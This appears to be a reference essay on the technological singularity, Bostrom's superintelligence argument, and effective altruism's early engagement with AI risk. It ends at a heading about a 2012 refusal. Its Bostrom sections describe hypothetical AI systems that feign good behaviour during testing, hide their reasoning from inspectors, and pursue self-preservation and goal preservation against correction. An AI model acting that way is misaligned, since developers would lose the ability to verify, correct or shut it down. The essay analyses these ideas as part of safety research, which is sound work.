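# The technological singularity and effective altruism's concern with existential risk

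## The singularity, existential risk and effective altruism

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually attributed to machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep for people to predict or control. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources, and to act on the answer.

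These three ideas developed largely separately. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea of the singularity from the 1950s onward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named existential risk in the early 2000s. Effective altruism began a few years later among donors and academics whose main concern was global poverty. The three are now often discussed together because many effective altruists came to regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a leading existential risk. Bostrom (2014) made the best-known case for that view in *Superintelligence*, using one strand of singularity thinking and discarding the rest. Which strand he kept matters because some claims about the singularity are much easier to refute than others.

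### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. In physics, the word refers to the center of a black hole. Writers on technology borrowed it for at least three different claims, which Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (2007). Yudkowsky had founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up AI development. It later turned to the dangers of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of interest, and took its present name in 2013.

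Accelerating change is the oldest of the claims. It holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong form adds that change follows smooth curves, which forecasters can use to estimate when a given technology will arrive. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and later expected progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

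The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) presented the most popular version of the idea of accelerating change in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil held that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade. On that assumption, the whole twentieth century contained about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first would contain about twenty thousand. He expected people to merge with their machines along the way, until no distinction remained. Kurzweil added that growth would stay finite throughout. The singularity in this sense is a period of growth so fast that its curve looks vertical to people without enhanced minds.

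Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, has a weaker basis than the general claim. The research project AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil put the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second, and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's production will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts could find no reason why a billion should be the threshold, since by the same calculation a year's production would already match all human brains in the early 2030s. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil accepted that software was necessary too, and expected brain science to supply it on time. Fisher and Severini also describe an older dispute about the shape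 of the growth curve. The physicist Theodore Modis argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the middle of an S-curve, which levels off, for an exponential curve. Kurzweil held that individual technologies do level off, but that a steeper successor takes over from each.

The second meaning concerns prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, reported that writers in the genre had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not plausibly describe a world run by minds better than their own. He attributed this change specifically to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through computers, large networks, close links between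 people and machines, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based much of his argument on a comparison between animals and humans. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments much faster still would surpass humans roughly as humans surpass animals. Vinge did not expect anyone to prevent this, because each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He did allow that the singularity might never come, because hardware might level off before any machine "woke up" if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed.

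Yudkowsky called Vinge's idea the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is only that a future with smarter minds will be stranger than one with better gadgets. The stronger claim, that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, goes too far. It rests on the argument that anyone who could predict a chess computer's moves would have to play as well as the computer, but a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win. This matters for existential risk because we would have no more reason to fear a completely unpredictable future than to be hopeful about it.

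The intelligence explosion, the third meaning, is a claim about a mechanism. Alan Turing had come close to it in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Turing's remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. The standard statement is a paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked as a statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. It comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) and runs in four steps:

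1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Most of what later writers worried about falls under that condition, yet it is often left out. Kurzweil, for example, uses the passage as an epigraph but ends the quotation just before the condition. Good was not mainly warning of danger, however. Excerpts from the paper on the website organism.earth include his statements that human survival depends on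 building an ultraintelligent machine early and that one was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century.

That forecast failed, but the four steps do not depend on it. The move from the third step to the fourth is the most open to question. A machine may well be able to design a better one, but the gains may still shrink with each round. Yudkowsky's strong version of the claim explicitly requires each improvement to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a critical mass of uranium sets off more than one other. If the average is one half, a first improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements, and the process continues until it meets some physical limit. Good gave no argument for whether the true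 average is above or below one.

The three claims support one another in their core versions, but their strong versions conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts the event horizon claim. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. Despite its name, the Singularity Institute put little weight on hardware trends. In a statement of its aims, it wrote that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would come, and that it suspected AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight.

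### What Bostrom kept

Bostrom dropped the term "singularity" in the first four pages of *Superintelligence* because people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of techno-utopian belief. Bostrom kept "the possibility of an intelligence explosion, particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence," and wrote that the book is not about technological acceleration, exponential growth or the various notions called "the singularity."

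Those pages include the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies, and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom declined to build on these figures because he thought there were stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously than fitting curves to past growth. The first of those reasons is Good's paragraph, which Bostrom quoted in full, including its proviso. He commented that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small. Later in the book, he presents his own model of how fast the intelligence explosion might run.

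Fisher and Severini doubt that Bostrom broke with Vinge and Kurzweil as fully as he seems to have. He relied on surveys of experts to estimate timing, and those experts may have held the same assumptions he had set aside. About 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized. The respondents' combined median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. The criticism has some merit, but Bostrom drew only what the book calls a weak conclusion from the surveys, warned that the samples were small and unrepresentative, and thought the respondents gave too little weight to late dates. The criticism also doesn't affect Good's mechanism, because whether the feedback loop is real doesn't depend on when it would start.

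### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out the intelligent life that arose on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Unlike ordinary disasters, such a catastrophe would affect everyone, and humanity could not recover from it. A conventional world war, however horrible, would not qualify because humanity could eventually rebuild.

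An asteroid strike is a simple example of an extinction risk. Bostrom estimated that an asteroid would probably have to be more than one kilometer across, and perhaps three to ten, to kill everyone. Objects at least one kilometer across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the risk in any one century is real but very small.

The second half of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive. In his paper, Bostrom imagines a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. If its government permanently stopped technological progress, humanity could survive for as long as the planet remained habitable, without anyone dying early, but it would lose everything it might otherwise have become. Bostrom presents machine superintelligence as a possible cause of either extinction or a permanently impoverished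 future.

A restatement eleven years later changed some of the wording. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, wrote of "premature" extinction and of the loss of potential for "desirable" development, and sorted the outcomes into four classes:

- **Human extinction**, before humanity reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain.
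- **Permanent stagnation**, in which humanity survives but never reaches that maturity.
- **Flawed realization**, in which it gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination**, in which it gets there with good prospects and later ruins them.

"Humanity" in this scheme means intelligent life that began on Earth, whether or not it still belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*. The word "desirable" brings a moral judgment into the definition. Unlike judging whether an asteroid has killed everyone, agreeing on whether a future is irreparably flawed requires people to agree, at least roughly, on what a good future would contain.

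"Risk" here depends on what people have reason to believe at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as the first human-made existential risk because nobody could rule out the disaster at the time. This makes estimates of existential risk uncertain. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. The 2013 paper gave 10 to 20 percent within the century as a typical figure among people who had studied the question, and acknowledged that all such numbers depend heavily on subjective judgment. Much of this work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at the University of Oxford. Bostrom founded it in 2005, in part to study existential risks, according to LessWrong's *existential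 risk* page. It closed in 2024.

### Effective altruism and the comparison of causes

Effective altruism began with the separate question of where a donor's money does the most good. Its best-known philosophical source is a 1972 essay by Peter Singer, which argues that a child's distance from someone able to help makes no moral difference. In 2007 two former hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends those that, on the available evidence, achieve the most per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Both groups focused at first on poverty and disease in poor countries. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when Giving What We Can and the careers charity 80,000 Hours held a vote to name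 their joint organization.

GiveWell began by comparing charities. Effective altruists went on to compare whole causes, such as malaria, factory farming or pandemics, commonly by three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem completely. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. Tractability is how much of the problem additional resources would solve, usually quantified as the share that doubling the resources would solve.

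The two problems below are invented, and the last two rows assume that small additions of money work in proportion.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by a complete solution | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Present spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Share solved by doubling that spending | 10% | 5% |
| Share solved by an extra $1 million | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Lives saved by an extra $1 million | 100 | 1,000 |

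Problem B is a fifth as large and half as tractable, but the extra million still saves ten times as many lives there because B receives only a hundredth as much money. Neglect alone doesn't show that more money would help, since a problem may receive little because nobody knows how to make progress on it. If doubling the budget would solve only half a percent of B, the extra million would save the same number of lives on either problem.

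In 2013 Ken Berger and Robert Penna of Charity Navigator, an American charity rating service, called it moralistic and elitist to weigh causes and beneficiaries against one another. MacAskill answered that such comparisons are difficult, and sometimes impossible, but often necessary.

The calculation multiplies the deaths a disaster would cause by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster that would kill 20 million people means 200,000 expected deaths, which is the scale of Problem B. Field trials can supply much of the information the table requires for a malaria program. For an event that has never happened, analysts have to judge both its probability and how much the danger would fall with more money, and a tenfold error in either judgment changes the result tenfold.

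## The argument of Bostrom's Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of building a machine superintelligence. "Default" here means the outcome if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. The argument has seven premises:

1. Researchers will at some point build a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence.
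2. The takeoff, which is the passage from that level to superintelligence, will probably take somewhere between minutes and a few years, rather than decades.
3. The first project to complete such a takeoff may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take complete control of the world.
4. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence need not share human values. This is the orthogonality thesis.
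5. Without special effort, the first superintelligence may have a simple and worthless final goal, because such goals are easier to program.
6. Agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
7. Human beings consist of usable matter, depend on resources that the machine could put to other uses, and might try to stop it.

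From these premises Bostrom concludes that humanity could easily go extinct soon after the first superintelligence appears.

Bostrom doesn't present his conclusion, or most of his premises, as certain. He calls human-level AI "somewhat likely" within this century, thinks a quick takeoff more likely than a slow one, and writes that the first superintelligence "might well" gain a decisive advantage. He asserts the orthogonality thesis more firmly, but only as a claim about what is possible in principle. The only point he calls certain is that human beings are physical resources. He warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and adds in an endnote that he doesn't know which ones.

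The argument needs every premise to be true, so the uncertainty accumulates. Bostrom treats five of the premises as merely likely or possible (all but the orthogonality thesis and the last). If a reader gives each of these five an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier premises are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. That would still be far above the "moderately small" probability that Bostrom thought enough to justify serious attention, and it covers only this route to catastrophe.

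### When human-level AI might arrive

To estimate timing, Bostrom used four polls of experts that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller carried out in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The table shows the median answers.

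| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on general AI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
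| All groups combined | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Fewer than a third of the people contacted replied, and only about one in ten of the Greek association's members did.

Survey respondents also estimated how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. Their combined median was a 10 percent chance of two years or less and a 75 percent chance of thirty years or less. The most-cited researchers put these chances at 5 and 50 percent. Bostrom thought a quick transition more likely than the respondents did, so the premise about takeoff speed rests on his own analysis, with little support from the surveys.

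Respondents also estimated the long-term effect on humanity, giving an average 17.2 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, which the survey equated with existential catastrophe. Among the most-cited researchers, the average was 7.6 percent. The large share of conference participants in the combined sample may explain part of the difference.

### How fast the takeoff might be

A takeoff, as Bostrom defines it, begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult of 2014 who has access to the information and tools of a developed country. It ends when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. He distinguishes three speeds:

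- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People have time to train experts, test different approaches and negotiate treaties.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can apply the institutions and security systems they already have, but have little time to build new ones.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Almost everything depends on preparations that people made earlier.

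Bostrom admits that history has no precedent for the two quicker kinds. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer still. He nevertheless considers a slow takeoff improbable, and explains why with a simple formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed for each further unit of intelligence. If a team doubles its effort and recalcitrance stays the same, the rate of progress doubles, but if recalcitrance also doubles, the rate does not change. Bostrom does not specify how to measure the three quantities, so the formula cannot give exact predictions. It is useful because it divides the question Good left open, whether the gains shrink with each round of improvement,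 into separate questions about effort and difficulty.

Bostrom argues that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, could fall around the human level. First, a machine might reach that level while knowing very little. If it could read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed, it could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. This gain would not be available to a machine that had already learned from such material, as the language models of the 2020s have. Second, the owners of a program that runs on one personal computer could buy enough hardware to run thousands of copies for about a million dollars, although expanding a program that needs a supercomputer would cost far more. Third, a single missing insight might hold researchers back for years, and its discovery could then take a machine from below human level to well above it.

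People may also misjudge how far AI still has to go. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's argument that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks huge to humans but is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. A machine that climbed this scale at a steady pace would seem stupid for a long time, then pass through the whole human range in perhaps a month.

Optimization power would probably rise during the takeoff. At first, promising results would attract more researchers and money. Later, the system might contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. Bostrom calls this point the crossover. After it, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

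#### A worked example

Bostrom illustrates the effect with a system whose intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months under constant human effort. He chose that period as roughly in line with past gains in computer hardware and software combined. The team needs 18 months to go from 1 to 2, and another 18 to go from 2 to 4, although the second gain is twice as large. Each unit of improvement therefore costs half as much effort as before. More generally, steady doubling under constant effort implies that recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I. If the human effort counts as 1, growth follows the equation

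dI/dt = kI, where k = ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 per month.

Now suppose that the system adds its own effort, in proportion to its intelligence. Let the clock start at the crossover, when the system contributes exactly as much as the humans do, and set I = 1 at that moment. Total effort is then 1 + I, and the equation becomes

dI/dt = kI(1 + I).

Its solution, starting from I = 1 at t = 0, is

I / (1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18), with t in months.

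The first doubling occurs when I = 2. The left side is then 2/3, so 2^(t/18) must equal 4/3, which gives t = 18 × log₂(4/3), or about 7.5 months. As I grows, the left side approaches 1 without reaching it, while the right side reaches 1 at exactly 18 months. Intelligence must therefore pass every finite value before then.

| Intelligence | Months with human effort only | Months with the system's own effort added |
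|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 36 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 54 | 14.9 |
| 16 | 72 | 16.4 |
| 32 | 90 | 17.2 |
| 1,000 | 179 | 17.97 |

No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, and Bostrom notes that the pattern would break down by the time the system approached the physical limits of computing. The model assumes that a single number can represent intelligence, that the system uses all its intelligence to improve itself, and that a system twice as intelligent does twice as much useful design work.

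The most important assumption is that recalcitrance keeps falling as 1/I, far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it. If recalcitrance stayed constant, the same feedback would produce exponential growth, which is rapid but never becomes infinite in finite time. If it rose in proportion to I, intelligence would grow roughly linearly. Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration and says many other paths are possible. He also concedes in an endnote that the chip industry's spending and staff rose over the decades in which chips improved, so hardware did not improve that fast under constant effort. Bostrom and critics of the growth model disagree mainly about whether recalcitrance would fall.

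### Decisive strategic advantage

The speed of the takeoff affects how many projects would go through it together. Bostrom compared six technology races of the twentieth century, including those for the atomic bomb, the first satellite and the first human in space, and found that the second country trailed the first by one to 60 months. A fast takeoff would be shorter than a lead of that size, so the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started. A slow takeoff would last longer than the lead, so several projects would probably advance side by side.

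A moderate takeoff could produce either one dominant project or several competing ones, because a small lead can widen. Bostrom imagines two projects that reach human level six months apart. Each then takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point where the system itself drives most of its further improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. When the leader finishes, its rival is six months into its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. The leader could then disable the rival and make its own position permanent.

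Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A world democracy would qualify if it could solve all major global coordination problems, so a singleton need not be a machine or a tyranny. The danger in this argument is a singleton run by a superintelligence that its makers do not control, because the future would then depend on that superintelligence's goals.

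### Why intelligence does not guarantee good goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the two theses about goals that he later used in *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, *Superintelligence* never defines "final goal." The commentary takes Bostrom to assume that designers could build an AI whose final goals stay stable and override everything else.

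The words "more or less" allow for two kinds of exception. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The obvious objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and have no motive to act on it. Bostrom argues that the thesis holds even if Hume was wrong. An agent's other desires might outweigh any motive that moral beliefs supply. A highly intelligent agent might also lack the relevant beliefs, or a machine might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing resembling beliefs or desires.

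Bostrom adds an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesdays. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom's argument requires only that kind of ability, because it determines how much effect an agent can have on the world.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could have a worthless goal, but Bostrom's conclusion also requires that someone is likely to build one. To support this, Bostrom argues that simple goals are easier to program. A program can easily measure how many digits of pi a computer has calculated, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably measures human flourishing, so someone in a hurry to get an AI working would tend to choose a simple goal like the first. This premise depends heavily on how people build AI, because it assumes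 that programmers choose a final goal and write it in code.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was working to build human-level AI, criticized this step in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He accepted that the argument had some logical foundation, but objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often discussed very bad outcomes as though they had shown them to be likely, when their formal arguments showed only that such outcomes were possible. He also thought they had mistaken a danger of one design, the machine that maximizes a reward, for a danger of AI in general. The first criticism applies to the orthogonality thesis taken alone. It is weaker against the whole argument, since Bostrom does give a reason, though a brief one, for expecting simple goals.

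### Why different goals lead to the same means

A worthless goal would be harmless if the machine pursued it without disturbing anyone. The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's reason for doubting that it would. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably adopt them. Bostrom names five:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist, even if it places no value on its own survival.
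- **Goal preservation.** If its final goal changes, its future self will stop working toward the present one.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning leads to better decisions about how to reach the goal.
- **Better technology.** More efficient tools produce more of whatever the agent wants from the same inputs.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

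Each of these incentives has exceptions. An agent might deliberately change its final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence. The incentive to gather resources without limit is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can easily expand into space. Bostrom writes that agents facing rivals of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile. His most alarming predictions therefore depend on the earlier premise that one machine gains a decisive advantage. Some critics of the thesis question whether real AI systems would pursue goals so single-mindedly.

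The best-known illustration is an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If it became superintelligent and gained a decisive advantage, it would turn the Earth, then more and more of the universe, into paperclips and factories. It would use human bodies and the resources people depend on as material, even if it had no hostility toward people.

Limiting the number of paperclips seems an easy remedy, but Bostrom argues that the obvious versions fail:

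- **At least a million paperclips.** The machine can never be completely sure that it has made enough, because its count or its memory may be wrong. Making more always reduces the doubt a little.
- **Exactly a million.** It stops making paperclips, but it can count and inspect them forever and build ever more computers to look for mistakes.
- **Between 999,000 and 1,001,000.** The same doubt remains about whether the number falls within the range.
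- **Any plan with a 95 percent chance of success.** The first such plan that the machine finds may be the one that maximizes the chance of success, with the same results as before.

The first three fail because the goal doesn't penalize the machine for using matter and energy. Even when the machine calculates a 99.9999 percent chance of success, another check raises that figure slightly, so checking scores better than stopping. A penalty for large effects on the world could change the calculation. Bostrom argues that finding a safe goal is much harder than believing one has found it, but he doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble.

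A goal that sounds kind can also fail, because a machine may satisfy the wording in a way nobody intended. A machine told to make people smile might paralyze their facial muscles into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. A superintelligence would presumably understand that its programmers had meant something else, but it would still pursue the final goal they wrote rather than the one they intended.

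### Why good behavior may not show good goals

Bostrom argues that developers could not reliably catch such problems by testing the machine in a closed environment and releasing it only after it behaved well. A machine with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well during the tests, he says, because good behavior would get it released. It could cooperate while it was weak and stop once nobody could resist it, a change he calls the treacherous turn.

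If a machine with good goals and a clever machine with bad goals would both pass every test, a perfect record doesn't help testers tell them apart. Testers who initially thought good and bad goals equally likely should still put the odds at fifty-fifty. The same record would be good evidence about a machine too simple to hide bad goals. Bostrom therefore thinks that experience with weaker systems could mislead people. He imagines decades in which smarter driverless cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders. Researchers would reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer, and would then wrongly apply that conclusion to the first machine clever enough to hide bad goals.

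An AI could make this treacherous turn without planning to deceive anyone. If its final goal is to please its sponsor, it might give useful answers and earn money for years because it has no better method. Once it could implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain, it would pursue the same goal that way instead.

Developers could also inspect the machine's internal workings instead of relying on its behavior. Bostrom expects that a sufficiently intelligent machine would foresee this and disguise its reasoning. In an endnote, he adds that developers might catch the machine if they could read its reasoning when it first realizes that it needs to hide something, because it would not yet have begun to hide that realization.

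### Why Bostrom wanted a solution in advance

People usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents. Bostrom argues that this would not work for a superintelligence that had gained a decisive advantage and wanted to preserve its goals, because it would prevent anyone from correcting it. A failure of this kind could therefore happen at most once. Tests on a weaker version might not reveal the problem, and a fast takeoff would leave no time to respond once it appeared. Developers would therefore need to work out before the takeoff how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers want, which Bostrom calls the control problem.

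Bostrom divides the possible methods of controlling a superintelligent machine into two kinds. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for example by isolating it or shutting it down automatically if it shows signs of danger. Motivation selection is the attempt to give it safe goals.

The book opens with a fable about the difficulty of learning to control superintelligence before it exists. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl chick that will grow up to help and protect them. One sparrow suggests that they first learn how to tame owls, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. The few that stay behind find it very hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practice on. Bostrom also accepts that in a slow takeoff, better solutions would gradually replace most of the earlier preparations. The case for solving the whole problem in advance is therefore strongest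 if the takeoff is fast.

This reasoning led Bostrom to an unusual view of research priorities, namely that a discovery is worth only as much as having the answer sooner than it would otherwise have come. Many questions in philosophy and pure mathematics could wait for a superintelligence to answer them, but the control problem had to be solved before one was built. Some advances in AI might do harm by bringing the takeoff closer without making it safer. Above all, he recommended analyzing which actions would help, since people could not yet be sure, and building up a group of capable people and well-informed donors who took the problem seriously.

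### What Bostrom took from others

Much of the argument was in circulation before 2014, and Bostrom credits many of its sources. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot stop had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems in papers that Bostrom calls pioneering. Bostrom kept the idea but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

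Bostrom draws most on Yudkowsky, whom he cites for the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein, for a growth model similar to the one above, and for the warning that a safety measure may work in one setting and fail disastrously in another. Yudkowsky described a runaway takeoff as early as 1996, in the essay "Staring into the Singularity." He assumed that computers double in speed with every two years of research, and that AI systems do the research. Once they run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The doubling times add up to four years, so the speed grows without limit as that point approaches, much as in Bostrom's example. Goertzel, who quotes the essay, notes that Yudkowsky later disowned parts of it.

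Goertzel concluded that nearly all the core ideas in *Superintelligence* had appeared in Yudkowsky's work earlier or at about the same time. He acknowledged that Bostrom had added many details and written more systematically than Yudkowsky ever had. Yudkowsky had presented his ideas to young enthusiasts, mainly in blog posts, online essays and mailing lists. In Goertzel's view, Bostrom gave these ideas the rigor of academic philosophy and made them persuasive to readers who would otherwise have dismissed them as science fiction.

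## How effective altruists came to accept the argument

Effective altruists came to accept Bostrom's argument by two main routes. In the United States, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky doubted it for years before he began directing large grants to the cause. At Oxford, one of the movement's founders was working with Bostrom before the movement had a name. Karnofsky's change of mind is better documented because he published his views at almost every stage, including when he refused to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors.

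### GiveWell and the Singularity Institute, 2007 to 2011

In 2007, the year GiveWell began, Karnofsky met several people who warned him about advanced AI, including Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and the researcher Carl Shulman. They pointed him to Yudkowsky's views and to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good. Karnofsky described these meetings nine years later in a personal account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He calls the group "pre-effective-altruists," partly because he could not yet tell that altruism was central to it; the writing he associated with them was mostly about rationality.

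Karnofsky accepted much of the reasoning at once. He thought extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and saw no particular reason to assume it would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge whether the Institute's work mattered, so he looked at who endorsed it and found few people with relevant expertise. He guessed that the experts had strong counterarguments and hadn't bothered to engage.

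In *Singularity Summit*, a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

In the comments, Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student at Rutgers University, argued that a tiny chance of success was not reason enough to dismiss the cause. A voter in an American swing state may have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, but voting can be reasonable because the result affects so many people. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people already alive, so a one-in-ten-million chance of achieving that cut would save about seven. Beckstead believed that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much.

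Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not trouble him if he could trust the figures. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. He objected to cases where he had no sense of the probability, but the stakes were so vast that he would have to pay on almost any guess. People at the Singularity Institute had themselves named this problem "Pascal's mugging."

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the Institute and published the notes. The Institute was small, spending about $500,000 a year, and $250,000 of its recent income came from one donor, the investor Peter Thiel. Its staff worked on questions such as how a program could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. They hoped eventually to assemble a team that would build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one.

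Karnofsky told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk. But he doubted they had the right team or approach, and wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognize, such as patents or commercial products. They answered that publishing general advances in AI might help someone else build a dangerous system. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as translation software.

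The Institute also told Karnofsky about Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas. He found nobody and became a donor. Karnofsky's own change of mind later depended on much the same test.

### The refusal of 2012

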